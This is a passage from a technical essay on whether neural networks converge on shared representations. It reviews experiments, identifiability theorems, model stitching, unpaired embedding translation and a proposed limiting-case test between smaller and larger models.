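Brains differ from vision networks in design and experience. *When neural network representations converge* (van Bree, 2024) discusses an experiment in which Chen and Bonner broke the activity of many vision networks into separate dimensions. They scored each dimension on how well other networks' activity predicted it and, separately, on how well human brain scans predicted it. Dimensions that were common among networks also tended to be the ones that brain scans predicted well.

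The same was true, to a lesser extent, of untrained networks. Design and inputs therefore explain some of the match, but the closer match in trained networks must depend on training. As van Bree notes, the brain did not learn from ImageNet, so the match is unlikely to be an artifact of that dataset. But the networks and the people were responding to the same images, and some dimensions are easy to predict from almost any system's responses. A dimension that tracked brightness, for example, would score well on both measures in any system that responds to light.

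In 2025 Joséphine Raugel and colleagues separated some of these factors by training versions of a single vision model, DINOv3, that differed in size, amount of training and type of image. All three affected how well the model matched brain activity. Models trained on everyday photographs matched it better than models trained on satellite or microscope images, as we would expect if similarity depends on shared experience. This doesn't rule out a contribution from the world, since everyday photographs show the same part of the world that people see. The photographs are also not independent of human experience, because photographers choose what to record partly based on what people notice.

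Models of molecules and materials have less to do with human perception. Also in 2025, Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly sixty of them. Some take a molecule as a string of symbols, some as a network of bonds and some as atoms in three-dimensional space. The models' internal representations were still often similar, and models that predict the forces between atoms became more alike as they became more accurate. A string of symbols and a set of coordinates have no surface features in common, so the similarity probably comes from the chemistry.

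The structure these models share may still partly reflect chemistry as databases record it. Many of the models learn from energies that researchers calculated with density functional theory, an approximate method for solving the equations of quantum mechanics. If the method makes a systematic error, those models can all learn it, just as weather models can learn the biases of a shared reanalysis. Edamadaka and colleagues also found that on structures very unlike the training data, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information and resembled each other because the models had failed in the same way.

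None of these experiments varies the data source, architecture and objective all at once while holding only the world fixed. The table lists the most informative study of each cause.

| What varies | Best study | Result | Remaining confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training itself, with architecture fixed | Usama and Chang | CKA is 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones | Untrained models may agree only about the wording |
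| Architecture | Chughtai and colleagues | Two architectures learn the same algorithm for seven groups, but features vary with the seed | Same small, complete datasets and same objective |
| Optimizer | Sager and colleagues | The same algorithm uses about 154 or 254 of 256 neurons | A single small task |
| Training examples | Li, Vu and colleagues | CKA rises with the share of common examples | Both sets come from one collection |
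| Objective, with images fixed | Li, Vu and colleagues | CKA rises as the labels overlap more | The number of classes rises too |
| Questions about one fixed world | Park | CKA reaches about 0.85 with no kind of question in common | Same architecture, and every task depends only on the map |
| Data and architecture together, in vision | Chen and Bonner, as van Bree describes them | Dimensions that networks share are also the more brain-like ones | Same test images, and some dimensions are easy to predict |
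| Data and architecture together, in chemistry | Edamadaka and colleagues | Models with different kinds of input represent molecules similarly | Common databases and methods of calculation |

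## What theorems predict about recurrence

The experiments do not separate several causes of similarity, but a theorem can specify exactly what two networks must share to guarantee that their representations agree. Most known theorems require the networks' data to have the same statistics. The theorem that comes closest to dropping this requirement assumes instead that the same hidden factors generated both datasets.

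### Similarity as co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues' proof concerns an idealized world made up of a sequence of separate events, such as a dog or a ball appearing. A network receives only observations of the events, such as photographs or sentences. It is a contrastive learner, meaning it learns to tell two kinds of pairs apart. Positive pairs are observations made close together in time, and negative pairs are observations drawn independently from anywhere in the sequence.

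To do this as well as possible, the network has to learn how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. The logarithm of that ratio is their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

Huh and colleagues show that, if the world is smooth enough, the best possible network represents any two observations as vectors whose inner product equals the observations' pointwise mutual information plus a constant.

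Suppose dogs and balls each appear with probability 0.1. If they were independent, they would appear together with probability 0.01. In one dataset they appear together with probability 0.02, so their PMI is log 2, or about 0.69. In another, where each is just as common, they appear together with probability 0.005, so their PMI is log 0.5, or about −0.69. Because the geometry follows these co-occurrence statistics, an optimal network trained on the first dataset places dogs closer to balls than to unrelated things, while one trained on the second places them farther away.

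Huh and colleagues extend the result from one medium to two by assuming that observations correspond one-to-one with events. Every event then has the same probability in photographs as in text, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between events is also the same, and the two kernels are equal up to a constant. For this theorem to apply, the networks' training data must come from the same events, and each pair of events must occur together at the same rate in both.

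Real captions don't correspond one-to-one with pictures. Suppose half of the dogs in the first dataset are terriers and half are hounds. Terriers appear with balls with probability 0.015 and hounds with probability 0.005. For a vision network, the PMI with balls is log 3 for terriers and 0 for hounds. If the captions only say "dog", the PMI for a language network is log 2 for both. The two networks' values differ even though both learned perfectly from the same scenes. Consistent with this, Huh and colleagues found that vision and language models agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

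The idea was also tested on colors. The arrangement of colors derived from their co-occurrence in images roughly matches the one that language models learn from text, and both resemble how people perceive color differences. So pictures and text can have similar co-occurrence statistics in practice, at least for colors, but the theorem does not explain why.

Huh and colleagues' proof also doesn't require events to be physical. They say that an event can be any variable that indexes observations, so a watermark would qualify, just as a dog would. The proof establishes convergence to the statistics of the data. Calling those statistics a model of reality requires the further assumption that the data are a fair sample of the world.

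### Which observations form a pair

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* contains a similar theorem for JEPAs, networks that learn by predicting their representation of one view from another. The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, which each medium encodes differently but without losing information. If the training pairs in both media link the same states equally often, and the training problem has only one best solution apart from rotations, then the representations of fully trained networks differ only by a rotation. This follows because turning states into pixels or words only relabels them, so both networks are solving the same problem.

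What a network learns depends heavily on how its training examples are paired. Take four equally common scenes: a dog on a beach, a dog on a street, a car on a beach and a car on a street. One network trains on pairs of scenes that share an object, and another trains on pairs that share a place. Each network has a single neuron, whose activity must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first network learns to output 1 for dogs and −1 for cars, and the second learns to output 1 for beaches and −1 for streets. Their outputs are uncorrelated, although both networks saw the same four scenes.

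For cases in between, the paper proves a bound. Let K₁ and K₂ be normalized tables of how often the training pairs link each two states, and let k be the number of entries in the representation. After the best possible rotation, the typical distance between the two representations of a state is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{k}}{\delta}\,\lVert K_1 - K_2\rVert,$$

where the double bars stand for the most that the difference between the tables can stretch a vector. The number δ is the gap between the kth and the next of K₂'s eigenvalues, leaving out the largest. It measures how clearly the k strongest patterns in the pairs stand out from the rest. In the example, k, δ and the stretch are all 1, so the bound is about 2.83, and the actual distance is 1.41.

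The experiments fit this account. Text networks shared more of their ten nearest neighbors with a separately trained image network when they were trained on pairs of captions for the same photograph (6.2%) than when they were trained on pairs of fragments from one caption (4.7%). In a test with video clips, DINOv2, which learned from pairs of crops of one picture, agreed more with an image network trained on crops (0.144) than with one trained on different frames of a clip (0.132), even though different frames are closer to being two observations of one scene. Agreement depended on whether the networks had learned from the same kind of pair.

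Someone has to decide which two captions belong together, either by collecting several descriptions of one photograph or by writing a program that produces them. The pairs are therefore another thing that networks can share for reasons other than what the world is like.

### Same predictions, same representation

Identifiability is the property that a model's predictions fix its internal representation, up to a stated class of transformations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved it for a large family of models that includes most image classifiers and GPT-style language models. Each model has a representation f(x) of the input and a vector g(y) for every possible answer, and it predicts

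$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

The theorem is that if two such models give every answer the same probability on every input, then f′(x) = A f(x) for some invertible matrix A. To prove it, take any two answers, a and b. The sum in the denominator cancels when we divide their probabilities, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(a)-g(b)\big).$$

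The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. If the representation has M entries, M equations of this kind are enough to solve for one model's representation in terms of the other's, provided the differences between answer vectors point in M independent directions. Getting M independent directions requires at least M + 1 possible answers, which a language model with tens of thousands of tokens easily has.

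For example, suppose M is 2 and the answers are dog, car and neither. In the first model the answer vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the entries of f are the log odds of dog and of car against neither. In the second model the vectors are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). To make the same predictions, the second model must represent an input as (f₁/2, f₂ − f₁/2). A dog photograph at (4, 0) in the first model is therefore at (2, −2) in the second, while a car photograph at (0, 4) in the first has the same position in both.

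The inner product of the two photographs is 0 in the first model and −8 in the second. So even models with identical predictions can have different kernels. An invertible linear map can stretch some directions much more than others, which changes distances and sometimes nearest neighbors. Agreement up to an invertible linear map is therefore a weaker guarantee than agreement up to a rotation, and two models can satisfy it and still have a CKA score well below 1.

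The theorem requires the models to share the set of answers, the number of entries in the representation and, above all, their predictions. They can differ completely in depth and design. The theorem covers only the last layer before the output.

The theorem also allows the training data to differ more than the PMI argument does. One collection of text might contain far more recipes than another. The theorem still applies to every passage the collections share, provided the same words follow each passage with the same probabilities in both collections and both networks are flexible enough to learn those probabilities.

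### Recovering the factors behind the data

Roeder and colleagues' theorem relates one network to another. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, relate a network to the process that produced its data. They assume that every image comes from a hidden vector z on a sphere, which might record an object's size, position and color. Each class has a center v, and its members scatter evenly around that center:

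$$p(z \mid c) \propto \exp(\kappa\, v_c\cdot z),$$

where κ sets how tightly they cluster. Some process then turns z into an image without losing any of the information. Under these assumptions, a classifier trained to perfection represents the image as a linear transformation of z.

We can see why by working out the right answer to the classification task. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives

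$$\log\frac{p(a \mid z)}{p(b \mid z)} = \kappa\, z\cdot(v_a - v_b).$$

This has the same form as the equation in Roeder and colleagues' proof, with z in place of f(x). In effect, the world is another model in the family, with z as its representation. A network that makes the same predictions must therefore have a representation linearly related to z.

Suppose one network learns to name animals from photographs and another learns to name vehicles from drawings. If the same hidden factors z underlie both collections, and each set of classes meets the theorem's assumptions, both networks recover z up to a linear map. Their representations are then linear transformations of each other, even though the networks share no images, labels or style of picture.

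The classes have to be numerous and spread out enough to depend on every factor. If no class depends on color, a classifier can discard it.

In simulations by Reizinger and colleagues with five hidden factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the network's representation explained 99.8% of the variance in the factors. The map explained 82.1% with twenty factors, and 65.5% when the five-factor examples clustered too tightly around their centers. It still explained 85.4% when the examples followed a Laplace distribution, which breaks the assumption about clusters. On photographs, linear readouts recovered many human-labeled properties better than chance, but nobody knows whether those properties are the true hidden factors.

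### Close is not close enough

Two networks trained in practice never make exactly the same predictions. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log ratio of the first model's probability for each outcome to the second's, averaged using the first model's probabilities as weights. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that two models can have a small KL divergence without having nearly equivalent representations.

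Suppose two classifiers both assign a probability of 0.9998 to a photograph showing a dog. The first gives 0.00019 to cat and 0.00001 to truck, and the second swaps these two values. The KL divergence between them is about 0.0005, so the difference is negligible in terms of accuracy. But the log odds of cat against truck are 2.9 in the first and −2.9 in the second, and Roeder and colleagues' proof uses such log odds to determine the representation.

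The general construction rearranges whole classes. In one classifier, the dog photographs might lie between cats and horses, and in the other, between trucks and ships. Making the answer vectors longer makes both classifiers more confident, so their predictions converge while the arrangements stay different. As the length increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between their predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. A score that would be 1 for linearly related representations stayed at about 0.001 or below.

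A later paper by several of the same researchers finds a kind of closeness that is sufficient. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. If the logits are close enough, the representations must be nearly linear transformations of each other. A small KL divergence implies close logits only if no probability falls below some minimum τ, and then the squared distance between the logits can be as large as

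$$\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}$$

times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, and the factor is at least 23 million. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the bound is too weak to be useful in practice.

So predictive success, the starting point of the no-miracles argument, cannot explain the PRH by itself. Something else must make networks alike, and the obvious candidate is how they learn.

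### What training adds

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, study deep linear networks, which are chains of weight matrices with no nonlinear steps in between. Fixed matrices before and after each chain represent the rest of a larger network. Two such networks can differ in width, depth and fixed matrices, and each receives the inputs through its own invertible matrix, which represents a different medium. Ziyin and Chuang prove that if both networks train by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples, every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other up to rotation and scale.

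Most solutions to the task don't have this property. We can multiply one layer by any invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse, and the output stays the same while the hidden representation changes. SGD selects among these solutions because its finite, random steps act like an extra penalty on large gradients. In effect, it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2,$$

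where ℓ is the error on one example, the second term is the average squared gradient, and η is the size of the steps.

Suppose a two-layer network has to multiply its first input by 4 and leave its second input alone. It could multiply by 4 in the first layer, so the hidden layer contains (4x₁, x₂). Or it could double the first input in each layer, so the hidden layer contains (2x₁, x₂). If both inputs vary equally and both outputs have the same noise, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 16 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 19 for the first solution and 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10 for the second, which is the lowest possible. Every run should therefore end with the second solution or a rotation of it.

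The result explains alignment by the optimizer rather than by the world. Ziyin and Chuang say that none of the mechanisms others had proposed for the PRH causes the alignment in their model. The networks train on "different data" only in the sense that the same inputs are encoded differently, and their target outputs are the same. The proof fails if the prediction error depends on the input, as it usually would if a linear network were fitted to a nonlinear relationship. Ziyin and Chuang also cite earlier work in which models trained on unrelated data did not align at all.

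Shi and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about linear networks because they idealize training differently. Their network is an autoencoder, in which an encoder E compresses the input and a decoder W reconstructs it. They model training as gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps and therefore lacks the penalty that SGD adds. Gradient flow never changes EEᵀ − WᵀW, so any imbalance between encoder and decoder in the random starting weights persists throughout training.

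For a single direction with encoder strength e and decoder strength w, perfect reconstruction requires ew = 1. If e² − w² starts at 1.5, it stays there, and the only solution has e² = 2 and w² = 0.5. If it starts at 0, then e² = 1. With two directions, one run might start with an imbalance of 1.5 in the first and 0 in the second, and another run with the reverse. Both runs reconstruct every input perfectly, but the CKA between them is only 0.8 for inputs that vary equally in both directions. More data can't remove this difference, because it comes from the starting weights.

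Shi and colleagues show that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes the difference. Without it, none of their 48 pairs of runs agreed closely on distances or neighbors at any finite amount of data, and neither did any of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data. With it, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. Image classifiers followed the theory only partly. On the larger of two datasets, pairs trained with weight decay agreed as predicted, but pairs trained without it also agreed on neighbors, which the researchers had not expected.

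Their other theorem concerns the objective. Two contrastive learners train on the same kind of data, one with a standard objective called InfoNCE and one with a "spectral" objective that scores the pairs differently. With enough data, they agree on which inputs are farther apart than which others, but a squared distance D in the first becomes

$$2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

in the second, where t is a constant in the model that generates the data. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The two learners have exactly the same nearest neighbors, but their CKA stays below 1 however much data they see.

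This kind of agreement can take a great deal of data. In a simulation with eight test inputs, none of 96 pairs of learners ordered all the distances identically after about 270 million examples, but 94 did after about 17 billion. Shi and colleagues' measurements are evidence that the theorem doesn't explain why real vision and language models agree better on neighbors than on distances, because the distances in those models differ mostly in their order.

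### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't mention networks or training. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the observations with hidden variables, or latents, and the question is when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he chose. Wentworth and Lorell show that she can be sure exactly when her latent Λ meets two conditions:

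- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions. We can work out the temperature from either region, and once we know it, knowing how the molecules move in one region doesn't help us predict how they move in the other.

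In outline, Bob's latent must also satisfy mediation, so anything the two observations have in common must pass through it. Each observation determines Alice's latent, so they have it in common, and it must therefore be a function of Bob's. Conversely, Bob could have chosen X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's latent is therefore a function of every latent Bob might have chosen only if it is a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

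Many useful latents fail one of the conditions. Suppose someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates between the batches, but neither batch determines it exactly, since a coin with a bias of 0.6 might give 590 heads and then 612. Whether most flips came up heads is almost certainly the same in both batches, so it is approximately redundant. But it doesn't mediate, because even if we know that most flips were heads, we should expect far more heads in one batch if the other had 900 than if it had 501. The theorem still implies that the bias approximately determines the majority. An exact natural latent exists only when some quantity that can be computed from either observation accounts for everything they have in common.

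The theorem allows for small errors in the two conditions, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other observations. It also assumes that they divide the observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way and that Bob's latent satisfies mediation. No one has shown that the internal activity of a trained network satisfies mediation.

The guarantee is also weak because Alice's latent can be any function of Bob's, however complicated, and Bob's can contain a great deal of extra information. If Alice and Bob were networks, a similarity score or a comparison of sparse features might show nothing in common even though the theorem held.

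### Different samples, different media, different statistics

Whether a theorem predicts recurrence across datasets depends on how much the datasets differ. If two networks train on separate samples from the same source, all of these results can apply once the samples are large enough, but the networks will also share the quirks of that source.

Training one network on photographs and another on captions of the same scenes is a larger change. Huh and colleagues' theorem and those for JEPAs and linear networks all predict that the two networks' representations will agree, because the theorems assume that neither medium loses information and that the networks share the statistics, pairs or targets that determine the solution.

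If the statistics differ, as with the ordinary photographer and the one at dog shows, the PMI argument predicts different representations. The bound for JEPAs allows some difference in the pairs but assumes that every state of the world is equally common in both datasets. Wentworth and Lorell avoid the problem by requiring identical predictions. Only Reizinger and colleagues' theorem predicts agreement between networks trained on data with different images, classes and frequencies.

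Their theorem relies on the assumptions that the same factors underlie both datasets, that every image reveals all of them, and that the classes depend on them in a particular simple way. Related work makes similar assumptions. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formalizes the PRH as the assumption that all observations come from one latent space. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) assume that each object has a small set of attributes and that all models encode these attributes along nearly perpendicular directions, though with different strengths. They then prove that accurate models will roughly agree on which objects are close, while their overall geometry may differ. They assume that the features recur, and their theorem explains the resulting similarity scores.

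We therefore can't use these theorems to prove that recurring features reflect the world, because they assume that shared structure exists. They do support one half of the argument from agreement. If common factors lie behind different datasets in the way Reizinger and colleagues suppose, networks trained on those datasets should agree, so we would expect agreement if the features reflect such factors. But the PMI argument shows that agreement can be just as likely when the networks' data have the same statistics, whatever produced those statistics.

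Even agreement between networks trained on data with different statistics would not show what the common factors are. They could include the blur that camera lenses produce as well as the objects photographed.

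## Transfer between models and the limiting-case test

Another way to compare two networks is to move something from one to the other and see whether it still works. We can also use the results to ask a version of Worrall's question, whether a better network keeps what its predecessor got right.

### Joining two half-networks

Model stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi proposed in 2015, joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. Researchers freeze both networks and train only a small layer, called the stitch, at the join.

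The stitch is necessary because networks rarely use the same axes. The first toy network detects a dog by adding 0.6 times its first neuron to 0.8 times its second. In the second toy network, the photograph of a car produces (5, 0). If we fed that directly into the first network's later layers, the formula would give 3, as if the picture contained something like a dog. A stitch that rotates (5, 0) to (4, −3) gives the correct result, 0.

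Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measure success by the stitching penalty,

$$\min_{s}\,\mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r)-\mathcal{L}(A).$$

r is the representation from the first network, s is the stitch, A is the second network, and A with the subscript is the part of A after layer ℓ. L is the error on the task. If the penalty is zero, replacing the early layers of A does not increase the error. The stitch has to be simple, usually linear, because a flexible one could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network to a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially at late layers.

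Image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights could use each other's early layers with at most about 3% more error. The increase was about 5% when one network was trained with labels and the other without. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two representations are, was less consistent. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 in the comparison with and without labels, and was sometimes 0 for networks that differed only in their starting weights.

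Two networks can stitch well despite a lower CKA score, because a linear map can undo stretching and discard directions that the task does not use. The third toy network's CKA with the others is only 0.80, but a stitch could shrink its overlong car direction. The penalty can also be negative. Bansal and colleagues improved weaker networks by giving them early layers from networks that were wider or had trained for longer or on more data.

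*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment bounds the stitching error, so networks with similar enough kernels should stitch well. But networks can also stitch well for other reasons. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) got high accuracy when they fed a late layer of one small image network into a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the stitch produced a representation that differed from the second network's usual one at that layer but happened to give the right answers.

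Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, went further and stitched clustered random noise into networks trained on handwritten digits or ImageNet. If the noise forms ten clusters labeled 0 to 9, a linear map in a space with enough dimensions can send their centers almost anywhere, including to where the trained network represents the ten digits. The stitched network then classifies the noise perfectly, though the noise has nothing to do with digits. The control with an untrained network does not detect this, because an untrained network does not sort its inputs into such neat clusters.

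A stitch trained to give right answers can therefore succeed when the two networks have nothing in common except that they separate inputs into the same number of groups. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that such a stitch can even exploit cues that neither network had used, and proposes a modified procedure that makes this less likely. A simpler precaution, which *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) calls direct matching, is to train the stitch to reproduce the second network's activations, without reference to the task. This requires running both networks on the same inputs.

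### Translation without paired examples

A text embedding model turns a passage into a single vector, so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. Vectors from two such models are normally incompatible. If we had both models' vectors for the same passages, we could fit a map between them. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method for translating between models without any such pairs.

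The vec2vec method takes one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages, and trains networks to translate between the two models in both directions. A separate network trained to detect translated vectors must be unable to tell them from real ones, translating a vector there and back must recover the original, and translation must preserve the inner products between the passages' vectors.

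To test the result, Jha and colleagues translated vectors for 65,536 new passages in batches of 8,192. They checked whether each translated vector was closer to the target model's vector for the same passage than to its vector for any other passage in the batch. Across the 20 directions of translation among five text models, this was true for 82–100% of the passages. Random guessing would succeed once in 8,192 tries.

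Six of the 20 translation directions are weak evidence because they connect three models built on BERT, an older language model, and their vectors already matched with 99–100% accuracy without translation. This is probably because the models share a starting point, which also inflates some matches between sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the other 14 directions, untranslated vectors almost never matched, so the high accuracy there is due to the translation. Accuracy was much lower on unfamiliar material.

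| Test | Candidates | Share matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from the same collection as the training passages | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Same collection, to or from CLIP, which also learned from images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The first three rows leave out the pairs of BERT models.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces vec2vec's networks with a linear map that is close to a rotation. The method first sorts each model's vectors into 20 clusters and measures how similar the clusters are to each other. Suppose one model has clusters for sports, music and chemistry, with similarities of 0.6 for sports and music, 0.3 for music and chemistry, and 0.1 for sports and chemistry. The other model has clusters P, Q and R, with similarities of 0.12 for P and Q, 0.58 for P and R, and 0.31 for Q and R. The only good match is P with sports,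 R with music and Q with chemistry. The method then uses the matched clusters as reference points to roughly pair individual vectors, fits a rotation to these pairs, and repeats the pairing and fitting many times.

With about 26,000 passages per model, Dar matched 96–100% of the test passages in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a graphics processor. So for these models, the relations among passages are enough to identify them, and a nearly rigid rotation is enough to translate them between models.

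Those percentages make the translation look more exact than it is. After centering, the average cosine between a translated vector and its target was between 0.49 and 0.71, and a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. A translated vector can still usually be matched to its target because the vectors of unrelated passages are close to perpendicular. This fits the evidence from similarity scores that models are more alike in which inputs they place close together than in exactly how close they place them.

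### How risky the prediction was

Worrall gives a theory credit for a type of result that its builders did not use. Huh and colleagues built their case for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (PRH) on similarity scores, which compare two models on the same inputs. The ideal form of the PRH also entails a different type of result, that we can translate between two models' vectors without paired samples. If two models have the same kernel, one set of vectors is a rotation of the other, and we can find the rotation from unpaired samples as long as the arrangement is irregular enough. (If sports, music and chemistry were all equally similar to one another, we could not tell which cluster was which.) The prediction could have failed, but it was mostly right.

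This prediction was still much less risky than Fresnel's white spot, partly because people already had grounds to expect the result. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* recounts that researchers had earlier aligned word vectors from different languages with a rotation they found without using any translated pairs. Even if the order of discovery does not matter, a theory gains less support from a result that others could predict without it.

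A failure would also have been easy to excuse, because it would have been stronger evidence about the training procedure than about the PRH. vec2vec is so unstable that Jha and colleagues trained it from several starting points and kept the best run. In one direction of translation, accuracy fell from 91% to about 0 when they removed any one of several parts of the method or skipped tuning its settings. Dar's method is much more stable, though it needed more clusters for one pair of models.

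The two cases differ mainly in what the rival explanation predicts. The particle theory of light ruled out the white spot, whereas translation should work just as well if text models are alike because they trained on similar text. Jha and colleagues conjecture only that translation works between models with the same objective and the same kind of data, and in their main test both sets of passages came from one collection. Its success is good evidence that the models share a geometry, but provides little evidence about why they share it.

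A riskier test would use models that should differ if shared data explains the convergence. CLIP comes closest to being such a model, and the results with it ranged from fairly good to no better than guessing.

### Putting one model's activity into another

A model may be unable to use a vector translated from another model. In August 2026, Cárdenas Piepereit tested this with four small language models from different developers (*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*). The first step was to train a network to convert one model's activity on a question into another model's activity on the same question. With 20 test questions, the converted activity was closest to the right question 45–50% of the time for three pairs of models, compared with 5% by chance. For a fourth pair, which included FLAN-T5, the rate was exactly at chance. FLAN-T5's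 encoder lets each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones.

The second step inserted the converted activity into the middle of the receiving model while it completed the prompt "Answer:". If the transfer worked, the resulting text should have been closer to the original question than to the other 19, as measured in the receiving model's own representations. This happened in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, and in none of 30 when the activity came from the wrong question. It never happened in the two pairs where Mistral was the receiver.

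The one positive result is barely significant (p = 0.047), and the 30 trials used ten questions three times each, so the uncertainty is greater than the p-value implies. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that transfer depends on architecture. The failure with FLAN-T5 fits that, though FLAN-T5 also differs from the others in its training. Architecture is a less natural explanation for the difference between Phi-3 and Mistral, since both are decoder-only transformers. They differ in size and in whether they were trained to follow instructions, and the chosen layer may have suited one better.

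Even the successful transfers were approximate. When Phi-3 was given activity from a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, it wrote about how many legs animals have. The transfer seems to have preserved something about counting parts but lost the bicycle as the subject.

### A limiting-case requirement for networks

Worrall requires a new theory to yield the equations of a successful old one as limiting cases. We can ask for something similar from networks, but it is only an analogy. A network does not state equations about the world, and no quantity in a large network shrinks to zero to turn it into a small one. The nearest equivalent is this: what a successful smaller or earlier model represents should be recoverable from a larger or later one by a simple map, on the inputs where the smaller model succeeded. In symbols,

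$$f_{\text{small}}(x)\approx T f_{\text{large}}(x)+b \qquad \text{for every } x \text{ in } S,$$

where T is a matrix, b is a constant vector, and S is the set of inputs that the smaller model handled well.

The map runs from the larger model to the smaller one. Suppose a small model has one neuron for dogs, and a large one has a neuron for terriers and another for hounds. Adding the activations of the large model's two neurons recovers the activation of the small model's one. We could not work out from the small model which dogs are terriers, but the requirement does not include this, just as no one expects to derive Einstein's equations from Newton's.

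The restriction to S matters too, because a better model should not have to preserve the small model's mistakes, such as classifying wolves as dogs. If such a mistake did survive, we might suspect that both models had learned it from the same data.

This analogy is useful only if it can fail, so we should define failure beforehand. The larger model fails the test if only a complicated, nonlinear map can recover the smaller model's activity, or if feeding the recovered activity into the smaller model's later layers spoils predictions that the smaller model got right. We should not count a pass if the map works equally well from an untrained network of the larger size. Newton's formulas are most accurate at low speeds, where his theory had its successes, so a finer test is whether the recovery is most accurate on the inputs that the smaller model handled best.

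In one respect, passing the limiting-case test would be stronger evidence for networks than for physical theories. Old equations reappear in new theories partly because physicists design the new theories to recover them, whereas engineers do not normally design a large network to contain a small one.

### Small models inside large ones

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, come close to running this test. They fitted linear maps with an offset, in both directions, between a smaller and a larger language model from the same family. They fitted the maps by direct matching, so the maps could not improve the predictions by a trick like the one with clustered noise.

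The important case for the requirement is when the larger model processes the text first and the smaller model completes the processing from the recovered activity. The loss in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token. The last column converts the change in loss into a typical (geometric mean) change in that probability.

| Smaller model, and the larger one it is recovered from | Loss of the smaller model alone | Loss with recovered activity | Probability of the correct token, relative to before |
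|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, from Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 54% |
| GPT-2 small, from GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 3.35 | 76% |
| Gemma 2 2B, from Gemma 2 9B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 81% |

These results partly pass the limiting-case test. A simple map recovers most of what the smaller model uses from the larger one, but the losses are substantial, especially for Pythia. The figures are averages over ordinary web text, so they don't show whether the losses fall mainly on tokens that the smaller model already predicted badly, which would be consistent with the test. Measuring the losses separately for tokens the smaller model predicted well and badly would show whether they do.

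Chen and colleagues also mapped the smaller model's activity up to the larger model and back down, which raised the loss by less than 1%. This result is weaker evidence of convergence, because a map into a space with more dimensions can usually be undone exactly, whatever the larger model represents. They had also trained the two maps to undo each other.

Individual directions can also transfer between models. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activity. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight tasks and applied them unchanged to activity recovered from Pythia-160M. On average, they were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model.

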